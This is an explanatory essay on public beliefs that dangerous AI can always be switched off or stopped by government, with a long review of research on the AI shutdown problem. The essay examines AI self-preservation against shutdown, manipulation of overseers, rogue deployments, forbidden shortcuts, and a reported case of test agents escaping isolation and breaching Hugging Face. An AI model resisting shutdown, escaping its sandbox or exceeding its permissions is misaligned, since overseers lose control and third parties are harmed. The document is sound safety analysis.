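# The belief that governments or operators will stop a dangerous AI, and its effect on public concern

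## The two beliefs and where they come from

In late summer 2023, the British polling company Public First asked people who saw little danger in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to explain why. *AI Safety Paper* (Dupont, 2023) quotes one answer, "You can shut down AI with the click of a button", and reports that many people gave similar ones. Other people who feel calm about AI believe the government would step in if it became a threat. Someone with either belief can accept that AI might become dangerous and still feel safe, because they expect somebody to stop the harm.

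The *switch-off belief* is the belief that people could always shut down an AI system that became dangerous. The *government-response belief* is the belief that government will act in time to prevent serious harm from AI.

The word "always" in the first definition means that the switch-off belief covers every future AI system as well as today's. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in 2026 that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and put themselves beyond shutdown (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Someone who agrees with him about current systems holds the switch-off belief only if they extend his remark to all later ones. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told CNN that a "kill switch", meaning a mechanism for shutting AI down in an emergency, won't hold up in the long run (The News International,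 2026, *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI*). He and Gates could both be right, because Hinton was talking about later systems.

### Some terms

An AI model is a program that developers train by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called parameters or "weights", until it performs well. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. The *operator* is the company or person that runs an AI system and can stop it. When a frontier model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop every copy. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. It may have thousands of operators who don't know of one another, and the downloaded copies keep working even if the developer turns off its own servers.

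An *AI agent* is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running code or moving money, while a chatbot only replies. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, describes a shift "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". Giella recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their testing environment and into a system belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, without permission.

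*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Journalists more often use the looser term "rogue AI", which Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, applies to systems that act outside human control or pursue goals that humans didn't intend. An agent could go rogue in that sense for a few hours before its operator shut it down, but if the shutdown failed, that would be loss of control.

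The worst version of that outcome reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement doesn't specify how extinction would happen or who should prevent it. Pollsters have used it ever since to measure public concern.

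### Holding one belief without the other

The respondent with the button did not mention government. Someone who reasons that way may have a low opinion of politicians and still feel safe, believing that an engineer at the company could cut the power. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, partly agrees. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, he tells Hall that a cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial" at a local level, where "you literally unplug a cable", but he thinks the job is close to impossible on a global scale.

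In September 2026, by contrast, the British government rejected a proposed last-resort power for the state to shut AI systems down. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model stayed available elsewhere or someone abroad built another, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Later that month, the UK's minister for artificial intelligence called on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). A voter who trusted this approach would expect the government to prevent serious harm, but would not expect anyone to shut down a dangerous AI.

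### From Turing to the power cord

The idea of switching off a dangerous machine is about as old as the worry about such machines. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, mentioned it in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, first broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that if machines came to think better than people, we should feel "greatly humbled" even if we could keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He granted the switch for the sake of argument and never said it would work, though the phrase quoted alone makes him sound like an early holder of the switch-off belief. In another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he said that at some stage we would have to expect the machines "to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Historians disagree about how much of this was ironic.

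Nine years later, Norbert Wiener addressed the belief directly in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He attributed the belief to "the man in the street", who reasons that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, so the machine must remain subject to them and its operation is "at any time open to human interference". Wiener thought that readers should reject this attitude entirely.

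Wiener argued that the premise that machines lack originality was already false, because programs that learned checkers could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His second objection, about speed, holds even for a machine with no originality. Human control depends on feedback, since a person has to see what is happening before correcting it. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no feedback about his body's position. An operator may likewise have a working switch but no timely information about when to use it. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off", Wiener wrote. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production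 should have stopped six months earlier.

In the article's best-known line, Wiener warns against using a machine with whose operation we "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" (often misquoted as "cannot interfere effectively"), because its action is so fast and irrevocable that the data don't reach us before it is over. This problem can arise even if the machine does not resist. With such a machine, he says, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

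Barack Obama, then US president, guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired* and discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. The interview appeared online on 12 October, according to MIT News. Ito said that AI with general abilities would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that one could watch for them. Obama joked, "And you just have to have somebody close to the power cord." An extract reprinted by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, confirms that the line is Obama's. Earlier, Obama had said that he told his national security team not to worry "as much yet" about machines taking over the world, and to worry about hostile people breaking into systems.

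Although the remark was only a joke, it makes the same assumption as the belief, that somebody is watching and will pull the plug "right when you see it about to happen". Wiener objected to the assumption that you would see it in time. The image of a single cord is also outdated, because a powerful AI system now runs across many computers and, as Scribner puts it, there is "no single plug to pull". Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory does have one big switch, but that for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

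The idea persists despite this. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said of dangerous AI that we "always have something to stop them", and he imagined the device as "a little gear".

### Four claims about government

Trump also held the other belief, at least that month. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Salina Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026) reports that he also claimed the administration had already stopped the AI company Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Statements like these, and polls about them, are easier to assess if we separate four claims: that government should act, that it has the power to act, that it is competent to act, and that it will act. Survey questions about AI and government often don't distinguish between them.

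The easiest claim to agree with is that government *should* act, and 53% of Public First's respondents wanted strict regulation even if it slowed the benefits. People can believe this without expecting government to act. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Everyone who signed the letter thinks government should act, but presumably they signed because they doubted it would do so unasked.

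Whether government has the *power* depends partly on the law. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", Trump wrote in a post reproduced in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Lieu evidently disagrees. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a means of suspending them, and would authorise three senior federal officials to step in when a system causes harm. His stated aim is for the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, which suggests he thinks it lacks them now. Power also depends on reach and, as the Cabinet Office points out, a law can bind every company in Britain and leave a server in another country running.

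Gates doubts government's competence because he suspects it does not understand AI. He said that talk of kill switches "just sort of shows how nontechnical various people are". He still wants policymakers to make monitoring safeguards mandatory, so a pollster who asked only about trust in government's handling of AI would struggle to classify him.

The remaining claim is that government *will* act. The same month, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to rush through a bill requiring developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down, but a single objection from a fellow Republican stopped it. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, shied away from action by Congress and said it was time for Trump to "summon everyone together" at the White House. Reassurance can be much vaguer than a bill. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* records that when the CAIS statement came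 out in 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". Looking carefully at a problem doesn't commit a government to acting on it, so listeners who felt reassured had to assume that it would act.

The government-response belief is that government will stop a dangerous AI in time, and that it has enough power and competence to do so. People can think government should act without believing that it will, and some may feel most strongly that it should act because they see nobody acting.

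### Six links

If an AI system becomes dangerous, six things have to go right for anyone, whether an engineer or a minister, to prevent the harm by stopping it.

1. **Someone notices the danger.** Wiener's factory owner fails here, with a working switch within reach.
2. **Someone can stop the system.** If a company controls the servers, cutting their power or their network connection may be enough. Vermeer adds a condition: defenders have to know where the system is running.
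3. **That person has the authority.** A technician on the night shift may have access to the machines and no permission to halt a product with millions of users, while a minister may have the permission and no access. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, says that companies have to settle their response in advance, and that without the right policies they have "no prayer".
4. **They are willing to bear the cost.** Shutting down a system means lost business and lost ground to competitors. "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", Vermeer says, even where building one is trivial. Dupont expects the cost to rise as AI works its way into the economy, and points to electricity, which nobody could now turn off.
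5. **They act in time.** People would have to decide when to pull the lever, Nitzberg says, possibly before they have all the information.
6. **The stop holds.** The system must not start again from a copy, and nobody else may run or build an equivalent. Salesforce, a business software company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" with the promise that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". That is a vendor describing its own product, and the product covers only agents that a customer has connected to it.

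The respondent's "click of a button" concerns the second link, as does most of what people mean when they say that AI is only a machine. Government matters mainly at the third and fourth links, since a state can give an official the right to order a shutdown and can force a company to accept the cost. But neither belief is a good reason for calm unless the other links hold too, and a chain like this is less reliable than it looks. If each link held nine times in ten, given that the ones before it had held, the whole chain would hold about 53% of the time. Nine in ten is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these odds for a frontier model.

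A fair defence of the beliefs is that the world gets more than one attempt to stop a dangerous AI. Vermeer thinks local interventions could be enough for the incidents so far, and operators learn what to fix from a failure that does limited damage. Today, a system keeps running if people decide slowly or not at all, but engineers could change that. Nitzberg suggests building a keep-alive signal into data-centre chips, so that each chip stops working unless it receives an approved message every minute.

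If the operator fails to stop a dangerous AI, a government might still stop it, but the two attempts would not be independent. The government would probably learn of the danger from the operator, or from the same signs the operator had missed, and it would be trying to stop the same system. If that system worked to keep itself running, both attempts could fail for the same reason. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore probably lower than the 78% that two independent attempts, each with a 53% chance, would give.

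## Whether an AI would allow itself to be switched off

Some critics of AI risk associate self-preservation with a fear of death, and see no reason for engineers to build that into a machine. They conclude that an AI would never resist a shutdown unless its makers had programmed it to preserve itself. If they are right, people who want to stop a dangerous AI only have to reach the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this view.

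### Self-preservation as a means

The standard argument that an AI would resist being switched off comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself, because a system that has stopped running can't achieve the goal. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) considers the roboticists' reassurance to nervous onlookers that "We can always unplug it!" An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that picks whichever action leads to the most good chess will pick one that keeps it plugged in. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the same calculation favours stopping the roboticist permanently, since a goal about chess includes nothing against harming people. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro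 remarks that his nine-year-old nephew easily explains this to friends, while adults at his lectures have stood up red in the face and screamed.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the off-switch paper, puts the argument more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only task is to fetch coffee may place no value on staying on for its own sake. It still has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if someone shuts it down on the way to the café. Staying on is an *instrumental* goal, one that serves as a means to something else.

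The coffee argument doesn't cover every program with a goal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from Google DeepMind. People can shut MuZero down when they like, whatever its goal is, because it has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it. The argument applies only to a system that chooses actions by their consequences, takes the possibility of shutdown into account and can do something about it. Even then, the argument gives the system only one reason to resist shutdown, which other reasons might outweigh. A robot that also had the goal of doing as its owner says would have a reason to stop when told.

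### Writing the off switch into the goal

An obvious fix is to make obedience to the off switch part of the AI's goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to do this mathematically in *Corrigibility* and found it surprisingly hard. They call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also avoid deceiving or manipulating them, repair safety measures that break (or at least report the fault), and preserve all these behaviors in any new system it builds.

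The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises a score, called its *utility*. The score measures how well the agent does its ordinary work unless the programmers press the button, in which case the agent scores points for shutting down. The programmers have to decide how many points a shutdown should be worth.

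Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 points, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent can give up one point of work to cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are as follows.

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
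| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent leaves its shutdown button alone only when the reward for shutting down is about the same as the reward for carrying on. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent does best by keeping people away from the button. Too large a reward gives it a reason to get someone to press the button, and Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach the button itself might deliberately cause harm so that someone else presses it.

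Setting the values of carrying on and being switched off equal once isn't enough, because the value of carrying on changes. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent stops being indifferent if it wins the lottery. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a correction called *utility indifference*, which keeps the two values equal as events unfold. The paper proves that an agent with this correction won't give up anything, however small, to change the chance that someone presses the button. It also shows two ways the method goes wrong.

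One problem is that the agent may make things that keep running after it shuts down. If it writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button takes slightly more effort, it won't make that effort because it places no value on what happens after the button is pressed. Pressing the button then stops the agent but leaves the machines running. *Human Control* (2023), a later formal treatment, therefore separates whether the system decides to obey from whether it and all its subagents have actually shut down.

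In the other failure, the agent causes its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The correction makes the agent calculate as though nobody will press the button, so it prefers to build a small arm that presses the button on tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, and the agent therefore values the plan at 10. By the same logic, it would arrange its own shutdown after any bad luck and dismantle anything that might shut it down after good luck.

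Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing the agent for deception. They rejected the idea because the agent would still gain from misleading people in any way the penalties didn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element, and concluded that "a corrigible solution to the shutdown problem does not yet exist".

These results concern an idealised agent that maximises one fixed score, and the authors say that simple, less powerful agents are easy to program to stop. They never expected anyone to install their button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) replies to them by adopting the approach in the last row of the table and making shutdown the AI's goal. A system that escaped human control would then turn itself off. The paper argues that the worry about such a system manipulating people into pressing the button is "not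 so serious", though it does not claim that the worry has gone away.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled a machine whose only aim is to benefit a person, but which isn't sure what would benefit her. It can take an action whose value to her, *U*, may be positive or negative. She knows which, but the machine has only probabilities for the different values. The machine moves first and has three choices.

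1. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene. She gets *U*.
2. It can switch itself off. She gets 0.
3. It can defer, which means telling her what it proposes and waiting. If she allows the action she gets *U*, and if she switches the machine off she gets 0.

Acting at once is worth the average of *U* over the machine's probabilities, written E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who judges perfectly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and gets *U*, or presses the switch when *U* is negative and gets 0. She therefore gets the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0). Averaged over the same probabilities, deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

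The larger of *U* and 0 is never less than either, so its average can't be less than E[*U*] or 0. Deferring is therefore at least as good as either alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A machine like this leaves its off switch working because doing so serves its own objective. The person has information that the machine lacks, and the switch lets her act on it.

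Suppose a machine can take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to a person who always judges correctly has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she blocks the action only when it would turn out badly.

Real people make mistakes. Let the person judge wrongly at rate *e*, so that she blocks a good action with probability *e* and allows a bad one with the same probability. Deferring is now worth

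0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*.

Deferring to the person is worth more than acting without her, which is worth 4, only when her error rate *e* is below one third. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 6.8, so the machine defers. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 2, so the machine does better to act without her.

If a more confident machine puts the probability of +10 at 0.99, and everything else stays the same, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. The person then keeps control only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. Someone who errs 5% of the time would keep control of the first machine but lose control of the second, though her judgement is no worse. Deferring helps when she blocks a bad action and hurts when she blocks a good one, and the second machine gives a bad action so little probability that it has less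 to gain from deferring.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a machine whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′(*U*) measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's true value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. Δ increases when the machine is more uncertain and when the person has better judgment. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped as unrealistic the assumptions that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular pattern. It showed that, for any beliefs and any errors, the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

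Sometimes a machine ought to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to let the child switch it off. Designers who make a machine extremely unsure of its owner's values for the sake of safety also make it less useful, and a machine with no idea what she values is useless to her. This loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the machine can learn what the person values only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

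### When the machine has the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about what its owner wants and then does what it estimates to be best. If its model of the owner is correct, the second robot never does worse on average, and it does better whenever the owner's orders are imperfect. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows orders only when they are the best ones.

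That superiority depends on the robot's model being right. If the model leaves out something the owner cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and may do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to give robots richer models and to err on the side of obedience for now.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows how a single programming mistake can remove a machine's reason to defer to a person. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour. In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. The machine is uncertain about those preferences, and the two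 values are equally likely. There is also a one-in-ten chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine score the −50 outcome as +54.

The machine learns about the person's preferences from her orders, but no order can correct the error, which is in the formula that turns preferences into scores. A machine with the error rates the risky action above the alternatives whatever it learns about her, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with the bad preferences, the person loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can never win more than 2, so she loses on average however she plays.

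Carey then hard-codes the shutdown, so that the machine stops on command regardless of its calculations. The person can now order the safe action and then a shutdown, which gets her 0.9 on average. But if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works, the losses return. Carey argues that engineers should rely on one small, verified shutdown module, because they are more likely to get that right than all of the machine's beliefs about human values. He writes that the theorems about deferring are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". I think this is the most damaging objection to the off-switch game, because people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake.

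Two further objections apply even without a bug. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI might not value learning, and that one that does might still not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, model a case where the AI and the person each see things the other doesn't. The AI then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational, because the person may switch it off without knowing something the AI knows. Letting the two share a limited amount of information can even make the AI defer less.

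### Useful agents and patient agents

Thornley asked which properties of an agent lead it to interfere with a shutdown button, and proved three theorems. In the first, he showed that, under conditions that seem innocuous, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. These conditions include having consistent preferences and being able to think at least one step ahead.

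An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but the second theorem makes such agents look rare. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It might discover 0 to 5 facts in a short run and 0 to 5 in a long one, which makes 36 possible pairs. If the agent can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent between the short run and the long run in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it may have a reason to care about the button.

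The third theorem is about patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to discover 101 later. Thornley shows that, under similar conditions, it would also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents would sacrifice more to prevent shutdown, and developers want patient agents because long projects require patience.

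Thornley doubts that the seemingly natural solution, training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, would give much assurance. An agent could keep people from pressing the button in many ways, including persuasion, and training against the ones engineers think of may produce only specific aversions rather than a general one. Engineers can't yet inspect a system well enough to tell whether its aversion is general.

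Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), relaxes the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. He suggests training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer five facts to four when both runs are short or both are long, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues developed a training method that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to vary the length at random.

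### The sceptics

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this remedy sacrifices too much performance. He describes a small grid world in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. An agent trained by the new method presses it only some of the time, however many coins it misses. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad argues that nobody has shown they are likely to when it matters.

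He accepts that staying on helps with many goals, but argues that an agent may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respecting what people want, could favour stopping. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. But a request to stop is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that gives any weight to human welfare should take that into account.

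This argument uses the same reasoning as the off-switch game and has the same weakness, since Carey's machine also receives the request, but the request doesn't change what it does. So the disagreement is about how badly wrong an AI's goals are likely to be. Thornley thinks that training could easily leave an agent with goals its designers didn't intend. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what we want, but says that such an agent is still very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned it not to. He compares it to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him.

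Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed, roughly, that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. If so, then in a new situation, for every such goal that favours shutting down there are others that favour staying on, and a shutdown becomes less likely the more ways there are of staying on. Thorstad answers that modern systems generalise from experience. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects on related grounds to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what most possible goals would favour tells us little about how a particular agent will behave.

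These are good objections to treating the theorems as predictions, and I think the snake example refutes the assumption that all goals are equally likely. Thorstad claims that the case for difficulty rests on assumptions that still need support, but someone could accept all of this without believing that people could *always* shut down a dangerous AI.

The sceptics have a stronger case about present models. Today's chatbots and agents don't consistently maximise a single score as the agents in the theorems do, and even *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that they are "too weak to present an immediate threat". Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that models usually stopped when the instruction was clear, though some were much less reliable than others. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues examined seven models, and none complied in every case. Thorstad accepts that some models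 resist in some situations and disputes only what that implies when the stakes are catastrophic, which no such test has covered.

Unlike MuZero, though, present models can process an instruction to shut down and, when they run as agents, they have tools, as the OpenAI agents that got out of their testing environment in July 2026 demonstrated. But most of them seem to lack a strong tendency to put the task ahead of the rules. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested for that tendency by giving ten models realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the official procedure was blocked and the forbidden shortcut was the only way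 to finish the job. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. *Instrumental Choices* cautions that taking the shortcut needn't reflect any strategic planning against people, but Omohundro's chess robot could resist being switched off without such planning if it couldn't finish its task while following the rules.

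## Whether operators could stop a system in time

Even if an AI system doesn't resist shutdown, its operator has to notice the danger, decide to act, and stop the system before it does serious harm. A good deal of evidence supports trusting operators to do this.

### Why operators look able to cope

The most capable models are closed, which means customers send requests to data centres the developer controls and never receive the model itself. Few manufacturers keep that much control over a product after selling it.

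Developers have withdrawn or paused models that misbehaved. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, and withdrew the update within days. In July 2026, the company disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its isolated testing environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

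The best support for the switch-off belief comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running once the company made stopping it a priority, as METR (2026) explained in a progress report that June.

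The companies could have left the exercise quietly before approving what METR disclosed about them, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central. It also expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop within months. The finding applies only to a company that is already investigating or has already made the shutdown a priority. Reaching that point can take far too long, even with software much simpler than AI.

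### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a program began trading out of control at Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traced the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July, Knight had been installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that activated it. The program had originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the program, which would now keep trading after an order was complete.

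The morning went as follows.

- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system starts sending e-mails that name the old program in an error message. It sends 97 of them to Knight staff before the market opens. Knight hasn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff don't generally read them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opens. The faulty server receives customer orders and answers them with a continuous stream of trades.
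- **Soon afterwards.** Senior staff see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit isn't connected to anything that could halt trading. The monitoring screen doesn't display the limits, and it lags when volume is high.
- **Over the next half-hour or so.** Technicians look for the fault while the system keeps trading. They remove the new software from the seven servers where it works correctly, and those servers start running the old program as well.
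- **About 10:15 a.m.** Knight stops the orders.

The system had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion, and it lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

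Nothing in Knight's system resisted a shutdown, but the technicians had no rule for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC concluded that they had needed "clear guidance" on this. Without it, they tried to repair the system, which required a correct diagnosis, and they got the diagnosis wrong. Disconnecting the system would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. It would also have interrupted genuine customer orders just after the market opened, which may be why people hesitated.

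Knight also gives little reason to hope that operators learn from small failures. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could fail in a similar way.

### A stop designed in advance

Stock exchanges solved part of this problem after the crash of October 1987 by deciding beforehand when to stop trading, so that no one has to find out what is wrong or decide under pressure whether to close the market. Under the current American rules, trading in all US shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply late in the afternoon. These *circuit breakers*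 halted the market on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and it reopened each time.

According to a footnote in the SEC's order, a trading group in another part of Knight had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. The faulty servers had no such cut-off.

An automatic stop can backfire. China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, which closed the market early on two of its first four days. The authorities then suspended it, concluding that it had encouraged investors to sell before the next halt. The American version works because everyone can see the index, the thresholds are far apart and a 15-minute pause does little harm. No equivalent index measures how dangerous an AI system has become. An operator can still set some rules in advance, such as ending a test automatically if an agent that should be offline reaches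 the internet, which would have saved OpenAI a great deal of trouble in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere, including on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of this activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

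The dates below come mainly from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and finds agents on the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that an intruder has taken over an internal service, and takes the service offline |
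| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alarm sounds at OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with that family of research models, and locks away their weights |
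| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family still running, and shuts it down |

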